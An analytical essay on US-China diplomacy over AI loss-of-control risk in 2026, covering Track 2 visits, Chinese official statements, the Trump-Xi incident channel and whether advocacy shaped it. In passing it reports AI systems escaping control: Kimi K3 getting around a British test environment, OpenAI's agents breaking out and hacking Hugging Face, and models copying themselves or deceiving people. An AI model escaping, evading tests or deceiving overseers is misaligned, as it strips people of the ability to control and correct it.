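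They arrived in Shanghai on 22 April and left Beijing six days later. They spoke at the Shanghai Forum at Fudan University and at the China and Globalization Forum in Beijing, and met privately with researchers, officials and people from industry. They went as private citizens, but wrote that they had "made the American case" about loss of control.

Beall used both Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint and stewardship, a sensible choice for an audience that might suspect an American of promoting American values. Elmgren explained how developers could supervise systems too complex for people to check unaided by monitoring them in several layers, studying their inner workings and using other AI to help.

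Kelly presented a method called indications and warning, which intelligence services have used for decades. Analysts decide in advance which signs they would expect before an attack, such as troops moving or hospitals clearing beds, then watch for them. Kelly's institute has adapted the method to loss of control, where one sign might be an AI system trying to copy itself to an outside computer. If the two countries agreed on a list of such signs, each could tell the other what it had seen without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe was.

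Their account gives far less detail about what they heard. They say they listened carefully, had some of their best conversations in hallways and over meals, and found a basis for structured dialogue, but they do not name anyone they met or report what any Chinese official told them. Having just made the trip, they also had reason to call it worthwhile. The account is good evidence that three Americans could discuss loss of control openly in China in 2026, including with some officials, but weak evidence that they changed anyone's mind. They planned to continue at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July.

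### What officials and scientists say about losing control

Chinese officials had been writing about the subject for some time. The table draws on The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. The safety frameworks come from bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

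| Date | Source | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First AI safety framework | Future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| 2025 | National emergency plan | AI security incidents belong in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics |
| September 2025 | Second framework | AI's intelligence might leap suddenly; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle |
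| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | AI should "always remain under human control" |
| September 2026 | Third framework | AI may show a self-accelerating trend |

Some Chinese scientists go much further. In 2023 Zeng told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, and signed both the six-month pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction. In June 2025 Yao warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks.

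Zeng has also made his case in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily (2026), which interviewed him about superintelligence in February 2026. In the Chinese text, he asked for an efficient international body able to carry out its decisions, and said it would be better to slow down a little and make AI safe than to rush humanity into disaster. The introduction to the English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), mentions the open letter that called for a prohibition.

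Seven months later, the foreign ministry called a similar proposal from Amodei fearmongering. The difference may be partly due to who was speaking and how. Zeng praised China's own governance plan, and his interviewer blamed "some developed countries" for going at full speed. Amodei runs Anthropic, an American company that many people in China distrust. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, wrote that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

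### The essay in Qiushi

The strongest warning in the official press appeared on 16 November 2026 in Qiushi, the Party's theoretical journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also warned that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, it might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

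According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative outlet. But some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Some analysts may also see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

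The warning also takes up very little of the essay. Qing Yuan devotes more space to deepfakes, attacks on power grids, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. On that gap, the essay cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models. Qing Yuan blames "individual countries", which any reader in Beijing would understand to mean mainly the United States, for repeated export controls and exclusive clubs.

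Eleven days later Qiushi's website republished the warning word for word in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so its editors evidently did not consider it a mistake. They published the essay's recommendations separately, in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026). These include better tools for spotting risks, safety red lines, and keeping AI under human control. The essay also recommends that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust before taking on harder ones.

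The recommendations don't include slowing AI development. A reader who accepted that AI might threaten human survival could reasonably ask why governments should begin with weather forecasts. Qing Yuan answers that rival blocs can't reach a full agreement soon, and that practical projects will build the trust they lack. MIRI's drafters would reply that there may not be time to build that trust first.

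### The world body China wants

Chinese leaders have called for an international AI institution for several years. In 2023 the foreign ministry backed UN discussions about creating one, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. The World AI Cooperation Organization was established in Shanghai in July 2026, just before the conference where Xi spoke.

Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. According to Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026), he promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, centres for applying AI in partnership with regional groups such as the African Union, and help for 30 countries in using a Chinese weather-warning system. These offers are attractive to countries with few chips and engineers, but they have little in common with an agency that would inspect data centres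 or stop a dangerous training run.

A campaigner could still build on them. Beijing has already accepted that AI needs international institutions, while Trump denounces "globalist" control, so in China campaigners can start with what such an institution should do. Beijing would be harder to persuade on inspections. Qiushi calls for each country to choose rules that suit its own conditions, whereas MIRI's draft would hold every country to the same limits. Even if the organisation adopted binding limits, American politicians might refuse to join a body based in Shanghai.

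### How to tell policy from positioning

Advocates naturally collect the most encouraging statements. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi, Li, a vice premier and several scientists to show that China wants to coordinate. Nearly all the leaders it quotes were addressing foreigners, at the UN, in Davos or at international conferences in Shanghai. A government has good reason to sound responsible there whether or not it plans to act.

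Instructions to Chinese companies and officials are better evidence. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in a plan for China's technical standards, a document few foreigners would read. The emergency plan and the May guidelines on AI agents also assign work to people inside China. Beijing would give much stronger evidence if it stopped a Chinese company from releasing a profitable model because the model might escape control.

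Analysts also ask how powerful the speaker's institution is. Lee, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, divides the Chinese bureaucracy roughly into two sides. The internet regulator and the Ministry of State Security want control over information and social order, while the planning and industry ministries want people to adopt AI quickly. They aim for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Researchers who worry about frontier risks seem to have far less authority than either side, and Lee sees little sign in public military doctrine that the armed forces want restraint.

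The security minister, Chen Yixin, showed his priorities in an essay in September 2026. He listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with hostile forces using fake videos to stir up unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and more Chinese technology, but not slower development.

Translation can hide this difference. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a sentence about "AI safety" may refer to rogue AI, cyberattacks or threats to the Party. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. When Xi calls for "human control", Lee asks whose control he means. A government could fear both rogue AI and its own citizens, and rules written to address one fear might help with the other. A developer that can reliably stop a model from discussing forbidden politics has learned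 something about controlling it.

Confidence in the state can also make the danger look smaller. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (Straits Times, 2026) suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. An advocate would have to explain why these measures could fail against a system that had already copied itself abroad or hidden what it was doing. That became easier in August 2026, when China's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

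Silence is particularly hard to interpret, because employees who say nothing about loss of control may be frightened, indifferent or busy. Chinese companies also do some safety work without publishing it. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly tests its models for severe risks but keeps the results private. Lee points out that a developer has more to fear from a politically sensitive answer, which could ruin the company next week, than from a catastrophe years away.

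### Making it China's own concern

Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, argues in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese leaders will take large AI risks seriously once they see them as a threat to China instead of a foreign demand. Chan's example is climate change. For years China resisted binding cuts to its emissions, and some commentators called the subject a Western "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold the country back. Then twelve government agencies spent four years studying what warming would do to China. Their 2006 report found that warming already threatened the country's ecosystems and food supply. By 2011 clean technology was central to the government's five-year plan.

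Foreign advocates who accepted this argument would spend less time asking Beijing to support their proposals and more time helping Chinese scientists test Chinese models, study what an escaped system could do to Chinese power stations, and report the results to the Chinese government. This would also be safer for the scientists, because nobody could easily accuse them of delivering a foreign message.

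The history of climate policy is less encouraging about a treaty. A year after the report, President Hu Jintao still insisted that rich countries should cut emissions first and that development was the priority for poorer ones. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, China resisted outside checks on its emissions. Clean energy also reduced China's dependence on imported oil and gave it an enormous export industry, while a moratorium on advanced AI would give its companies nothing similar to sell. Chan's approach looks more likely to get China to adopt strict safety rules than to accept foreign inspectors.

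### Do the talks mainly help China?

Sceptics think Beijing gets more from these conversations than anyone else does. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) argues that Beijing can win friends in developing countries and markets for its companies even if its engagement is "more performative than substantive". Wong and Fedasiuk also think China judges a model's safety first by whether it threatens the regime. One safety benchmark from a government think tank tests how models handle sensitive politics, including territorial claims. *Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues), a report funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, lists signals about AI safety among the ways China carries out its wider AI strategy.

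Some Chinese experts are frank about this kind of motive. An essay from Tsinghua CISS says American companies, Europe and China each talk about AI risk in ways that suit them. China's phrase, "AI safety is a global public good", challenges Western dominance and supports a world with several centres of power.

A more suspicious view is that China talks to gain time or to get American chip controls relaxed. Qing Yuan's essay gives this some support, saying that export controls have damaged trust between the great powers and so held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. An American negotiator could easily read that as a hint that China wants the controls relaxed in return for cooperation. Many in Beijing, in turn, suspect American motives. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account affiliated with the state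 broadcaster warned that safety talks could be another attempt to contain China.

Talks alone do not gain China any time, because American companies keep training their models while scholars meet in Munich. China would gain only if the United States slowed down or sold it more chips as a reward for talking, and Washington can refuse both. Thorbecke therefore wants safety talks kept apart from trade, with the modest aim of letting each side see what the other fears and what it is doing about it. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which it calls modest and pragmatic. Each country would make its own systems safer, so neither would have to trust the other very much.

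The Center for American Progress did not expect talks in September 2026 to produce a treaty, but thought it would be foolish not to find out whether China would discuss loss of control and the pace of development. Singer (2026), a Carnegie researcher, admitted there would "never be a good time" for such diplomacy, but argued that 2026 was much better than 2024.

These replies work well for exchanges of information but less well for a treaty. Negotiators of any moratorium that restricted AI chips, as MIRI's would, could hardly leave out export controls. Even technical exchanges carry some risk, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

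Sceptics can also doubt that China would enforce an agreement at home. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a study of how AI treaties might fail, describes Chinese enforcement as "selective and uneven" and says that regulators often lack the independence to enforce even national law. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* gives a more hopeful account of the government's willingness to prepare for disasters, though such preparation is easier than enforcing a ban.

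*Local Detours on a Narrow Path* also gives a more encouraging example, China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work alongside Chinese regulators. The comparison is imperfect because China, as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI treaty on those terms would let Beijing leave out any site it wanted to hide.

### Suspicion at home

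Americans who talk to Beijing also have to defend themselves in Washington. In September 2026 Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China, Lee reports. It would be easy to make that accusation against anyone who had just returned from discussing loss of control over AI in Shanghai.

Sanders took a more public risk than Kelly's group. On 29 April 2026, the day after the three men left Beijing, he held a panel on Capitol Hill at which Zeng and Xue appeared by video. Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe, which helped Sanders show that Chinese experts share the fear. But Wong and Fedasiuk cite the same panel as part of China's diplomatic offensive, because Zeng and Xue are both active in Beijing's governance efforts. The same objection could be made to any Chinese expert influential enough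 to be worth inviting.

The choice of host can also cause trouble. Kelly's group spoke at a Beijing forum organized by the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank led by Wang Huiyao. In 2018 Marco Rubio, then a senator, objected when a Washington institute invited Wang without mentioning his links to the United Front, the Party's network for building influence at home and abroad. A hostile congressional aide could find the connection in minutes, though speaking at a forum does not make a guest responsible for the host's politics.

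Wong and Fedasiuk argue that the United States should take part in international AI governance so that China does not write the rules alone. Kelly and colleagues likewise argue that Americans should be present while others build the frameworks, and they insist that common cause on shared risks "is not a concession". Kelly's years in the FBI and Beall's at the Pentagon make them harder to dismiss as naive.

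Groups that follow them can reduce suspicion by publishing their funding, their itinerary and the arguments they made. They should also be able to show that nobody in Beijing directed them, because American law requires people who do political work at a foreign government's request to register as its agents. Whether to name the people they met is harder to decide. Critics in Washington would like to see the names, but a Chinese official who had spoken frankly about losing control of AI might get into trouble if named.

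## Did advocacy change what the leaders agreed in 2026?

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. They agreed that their governments would talk about AI and warn each other of serious incidents, and an American official says they also agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions. They did not agree to slow or limit the development of AI. Campaigners who wanted more might have influenced this result, but several other factors also pushed the leaders toward it.

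### From Beijing to Washington

The official dialogue began before most of the campaigning. In San Francisco in November 2023, Xi and President Biden agreed to start it, according to Fudan University, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander call that meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Xiao pointed out in September 2026 that the two governments had held no official AI talks since.

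Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 (Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026)). On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

Officials took up the subject again at trade talks in the United States on the weekend of 19 and 20 September. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents. China's commerce ministry said this was the first time the two countries had held a dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

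Xi arrived in Washington on Wednesday 23 September and held his summit with Trump over the next two days. On the day he arrived, the UN Security Council met in New York to discuss AI and international security. Roytburg reports that France organised the session to address malicious use and the risk of losing control of advanced models. The ambassadors heard briefings from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked in July. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were also invited.

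At the session, Altman and Amodei asked governments for safeguards, but they had made their more specific requests elsewhere. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and wanted independent evaluators to have complete access to the leading laboratories. Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him. Altman and Amodei also wanted the United States and China to slow down together.

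OpenAI made a smaller request in the week of the summit, asking governments and critical infrastructure operators to set up "secure channels of communication" for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

### What campaigners wanted and what they got

The boldest requests got nowhere.

| Who asked | What they wanted | What the two governments agreed |
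|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A ceiling on training, with inspectors | Nothing similar |
| Signers of FLI's 2025 statement | A prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe | Nothing similar |
| Amodei and Altman | A joint slowdown | Nothing; both governments dismissed the idea |
| Brendan Steinhauser | An "enforceable" and "verifiable" deal | A dialogue and a channel, with no enforcement or verification |
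| Representative Ro Khanna | Basic inspections and safety standards | No inspections; the Americans expect to exchange testing methods |
| Signers of the Red Lines call | Clear limits by the end of 2026 | By Bessent's account, human involvement in major military decisions |

The governments came closer to meeting the more modest requests. Xiao had proposed emergency contact points on 3 September, and the governments agreed on a channel three weeks later, though they did not say publicly who would answer a message. The Center for American Progress had wanted the two sides to find a way to define urgent safety concerns. They agreed to exchange views on risks, which could include working out such a definition but doesn't have to.

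A request was more likely to match what the leaders agreed if both governments were already comfortable with it, whether or not anyone in either government had read it. The matches are therefore weak evidence that advocacy influenced the agreement.

### Two accounts of the same summit

The White House and China's State Council described the agreement in almost identical terms. Both passages, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. Neither mentions limits, inspections or penalties.

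The two governments differed slightly in what they called the subject. The White House called it "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's new name for all AI, and said that both countries had agreed to use that name. The State Council and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called it AI. Chinese officials were still calling it AI two months later, so if Xi did accept the new name, they had not adopted it.

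The White House also promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council promised it "in November 2026". A meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording.

The governments disagreed more seriously about what the dialogue was for. Beijing saw it as one part of a larger international system that Trump had just refused to join. On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He answered that the UN should be the main channel, and described the talks with Washington as part of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). A few days earlier, Trump had told the UN that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

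### Did the dialogue meet?

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). Her answer suggests the foreign ministry was not in charge of the dialogue.

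A Chinese negotiator told Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account, that the September talks had been very short of time and that the two countries had left specific questions for November. The account's commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists three subjects they could take up. They could define a major risk and decide what model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. They could settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to. They could also give other countries more say.

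In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later the talks were still due, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

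Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. On 24 November the business magazine Caixin published a commentary in which the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the dialogue next discuss developers' duties before they release a system. Caixin still described the next session as set for that month.

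The White House could perhaps count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. It would be a poor substitute for the working session that Yuyuan Tantian described, because presidents are unlikely to settle details such as how many hours a government has to report an escaped model.

Trump and Xi may also have reached an agreement on military AI in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, which he called very important. This would go beyond the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) shows that Bessent described the agreement inconsistently, referring first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally to launching a "major military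 operation". A drone that chose its own target in a war already under way would violate the first version but might not violate the third.

The two leaders set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Xinhua's account mentions neither these nor a military pledge. Until Beijing confirms them in writing, the guardrails and the pledge are best treated as American accounts of what the leaders discussed.

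### What else could explain the result?

Campaigners wanted the leaders to cooperate on AI, and in a small way the leaders did. How much credit the campaigners deserve depends on how likely this was without them. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that campaigners had real influence. They also think the governments would have an 80% chance of setting up an incident channel if campaigners had influence, and a 60% chance if they didn't. Once the channel exists, they should raise their estimate of the chance of influence only from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%.

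Binding limits would have been much stronger evidence of influence. If they had a 5% chance with influence and a 1% chance without it, the same calculation would give 83%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a modest agreement that both governments had other reasons to make is weak evidence about whether advocacy worked.

In May, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue. Events in July and September could not have caused that decision, but they could have affected the incident channel, which came later.

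The channel for reporting AI incidents may have been a response to real ones. OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape in July, and Anthropic and Google have disclosed incidents of their own. Governments that had read this news would probably want such a channel. Xiao gave the growing number of incidents as a reason to resume talks. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that both countries would need to know immediately if a model escaped, and that the channel was a first step towards this. The evidence is good but circumstantial, because neither government mentioned a real incident when it described the channel. A draft that mentioned the July break-in, or a negotiator who cited it, would confirm the link.

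**Company warnings.** ABC News reports that the executives' remarks helped set the stage for the summit. Altman and Musk also attended the state dinner on 24 September, which gave them access to both presidents. But OpenAI published its request for secure channels only in the week of the summit, and Bessent was already working on the channel the weekend before. OpenAI may have asked privately earlier. A record of such a meeting, or an official crediting the company, would settle the question, but Bessent and the White House credited no company in the passages that reporters quoted. Trump's public response to Amodei was hostile. In one post, he called the existential threat a "hoax" and named Amodei while boasting of the government's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

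The UN's scientific panel on AI, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, issued a brief on 21 September about the OpenAI break-in and the risk of losing human control. Borenstein reports that it warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. The brief probably had very little effect on the agreement. It appeared after the preparatory talks had ended, and Trump rejected UN oversight the next day. If negotiators had used the brief, one might expect to find its definitions or findings in the agreement, but the published terms contain no definitions.

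**Trade bargaining** is the explanation with the best documentary support, because China's commerce ministry placed the September dialogue within the trade talks and the US treasury secretary negotiated the AI channel. The two governments announced it alongside plans for lower tariffs on up to $30 billion of goods each way and a Chinese promise to buy American coal (The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026)). Trade explains who negotiated and when, but showing that it also explains why they agreed would require evidence that one side made a concession in return for the channel.

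The evidence points against the obvious explanation that Beijing agreed to talk in return for relief on chips. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

**The leaders' own aims.** Trump wanted to preserve the American lead in AI, and said in September that this made him reluctant to add new guardrails. Xi wanted stable relations with Washington. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed in the earlier talks to treat the AI dialogue partly as a "cooperation pillar" for the whole relationship, much like past climate talks. Guo's remarks in September fit this account. A dialogue that set no limits on AI let Xi show that relations were improving and let Trump avoid slowing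 American companies.

Their aims also explain why the agreement was so weak, which the incidents and warnings cannot. If the two governments had acted mainly out of fear after July's break-in, they would surely have defined an incident before announcing a channel for reporting one.

Advocates could prove their influence if the agreement contained a distinctive phrase or mechanism from one of their proposals, or if an official named the person who had suggested it. The agreement is too general to provide the first kind of proof. Xiao proposed emergency contacts, but Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and any diplomat could have thought of copying it.

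Private talks between experts are more likely than public campaigns to have influenced what the leaders agreed, because some took place early enough to do so. Steven Kelly's group left Beijing about two weeks before Trump arrived, and scholars from Tsinghua and Brookings had been meeting since 2019. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state media outlet, spoke to central participants in such Track 2 talks, a former OpenAI engineer and a California state senator. This shows that Chinese state media were interested in these people's views, but not that negotiators were.

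The evidence suggests, at most, that experts helped supply a list of modest options to two presidents who already wanted to announce something. Steinhauser's article and the Center for American Progress report appeared less than a month before the Washington summit, long after the decision to talk. The Sanders-Casar bill reached Congress on the day Xi arrived. Campaigners may have had an indirect effect by making AI company employees and executives more willing to speak, but nobody has shown that this influenced Bessent's negotiations.

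### A first step or an empty one?

Supporters of the channel mostly value its potential. The September summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which would be useful if an AI system set off a false alarm. Some analysts told The News International that the AI channel might matter more in the long run than the tariff truce.

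Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, was more cautious. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable in their competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

Sceptics can point to how much the leaders left unsettled. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Yuyuan Tantian shared this concern and wrote that the arrangement must not remain a verbal promise. In May, specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* had already questioned how promising the new dialogues were. Wong and Fedasiuk suspect that much of China's engagement on AI safety is for show, and they could fairly say that nothing since May has tested their view.

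The details matter because each government has a reason to stay silent. If an American model escaped, warning Beijing would reveal what the model could do and which defences had failed. Washington would also first have to learn of the escape from the company. If the agreement specified which incidents governments must report and by when, staying silent would breach it. Under the September terms, a government that said nothing could claim the incident was not serious enough to report.

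The channel could still be worth having without such rules. If a government believed its own escaped model was about to damage the other country's power stations, it could use the channel to explain quickly that this was not an attack. But by then, control would already have failed, and campaigners want governments to prevent that failure.

Tensions in the wider relationship could also undo what the two governments have agreed. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said that new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington could test the truce. Trade officials run the AI talks, so a quarrel over tariffs could easily stop the talks. Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

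### Could smaller states start without them?

Shortly before the General Assembly in September, the leaders of more than 20 countries, mostly in Europe, called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. They warned that the technology could outpace people's ability to control it. Roytburg reports that neither the United States nor China supported the call.

These countries could still sign an agreement among themselves. More than 120 states signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. But giving up mines protects a country's own people whatever its neighbours do, while a country that gave up superintelligence could still be harmed by a system that escaped from a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is a closer comparison, and no country that has such weapons has joined it.

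The European countries have some power over companies elsewhere. They could bar a developer from selling its models to their citizens unless it accepted inspections, and few companies would want to lose so many customers. But a company can train a dangerous model and use it only internally, so a ban on sales would not prevent the accidents that campaigners fear most.

The Netherlands has more leverage because it exports chip-making machines. If the Dutch government joined the agreement and stopped exporting them, chipmakers in Taiwan could not easily expand, and American developers would eventually run short of chips. But existing factories would keep working, and Washington has leverage too because the machines contain American parts. The Dutch government seems very unlikely to take such a risk for a treaty that the United States opposed.

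A smaller agreement might do more good as a trial. Its members could decide what counts as a serious incident, report such incidents to one another, and let inspectors practise in their own data centres. If the methods worked, Washington and Beijing could adopt them later without trusting their rival's design.

Britain can try this when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said that "AI for good" will be the main focus. The G20 includes the United States and China, and either could block a strong text. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He would find a shared definition of a serious incident easier to accept, because his own channel with Beijing cannot work well without one.
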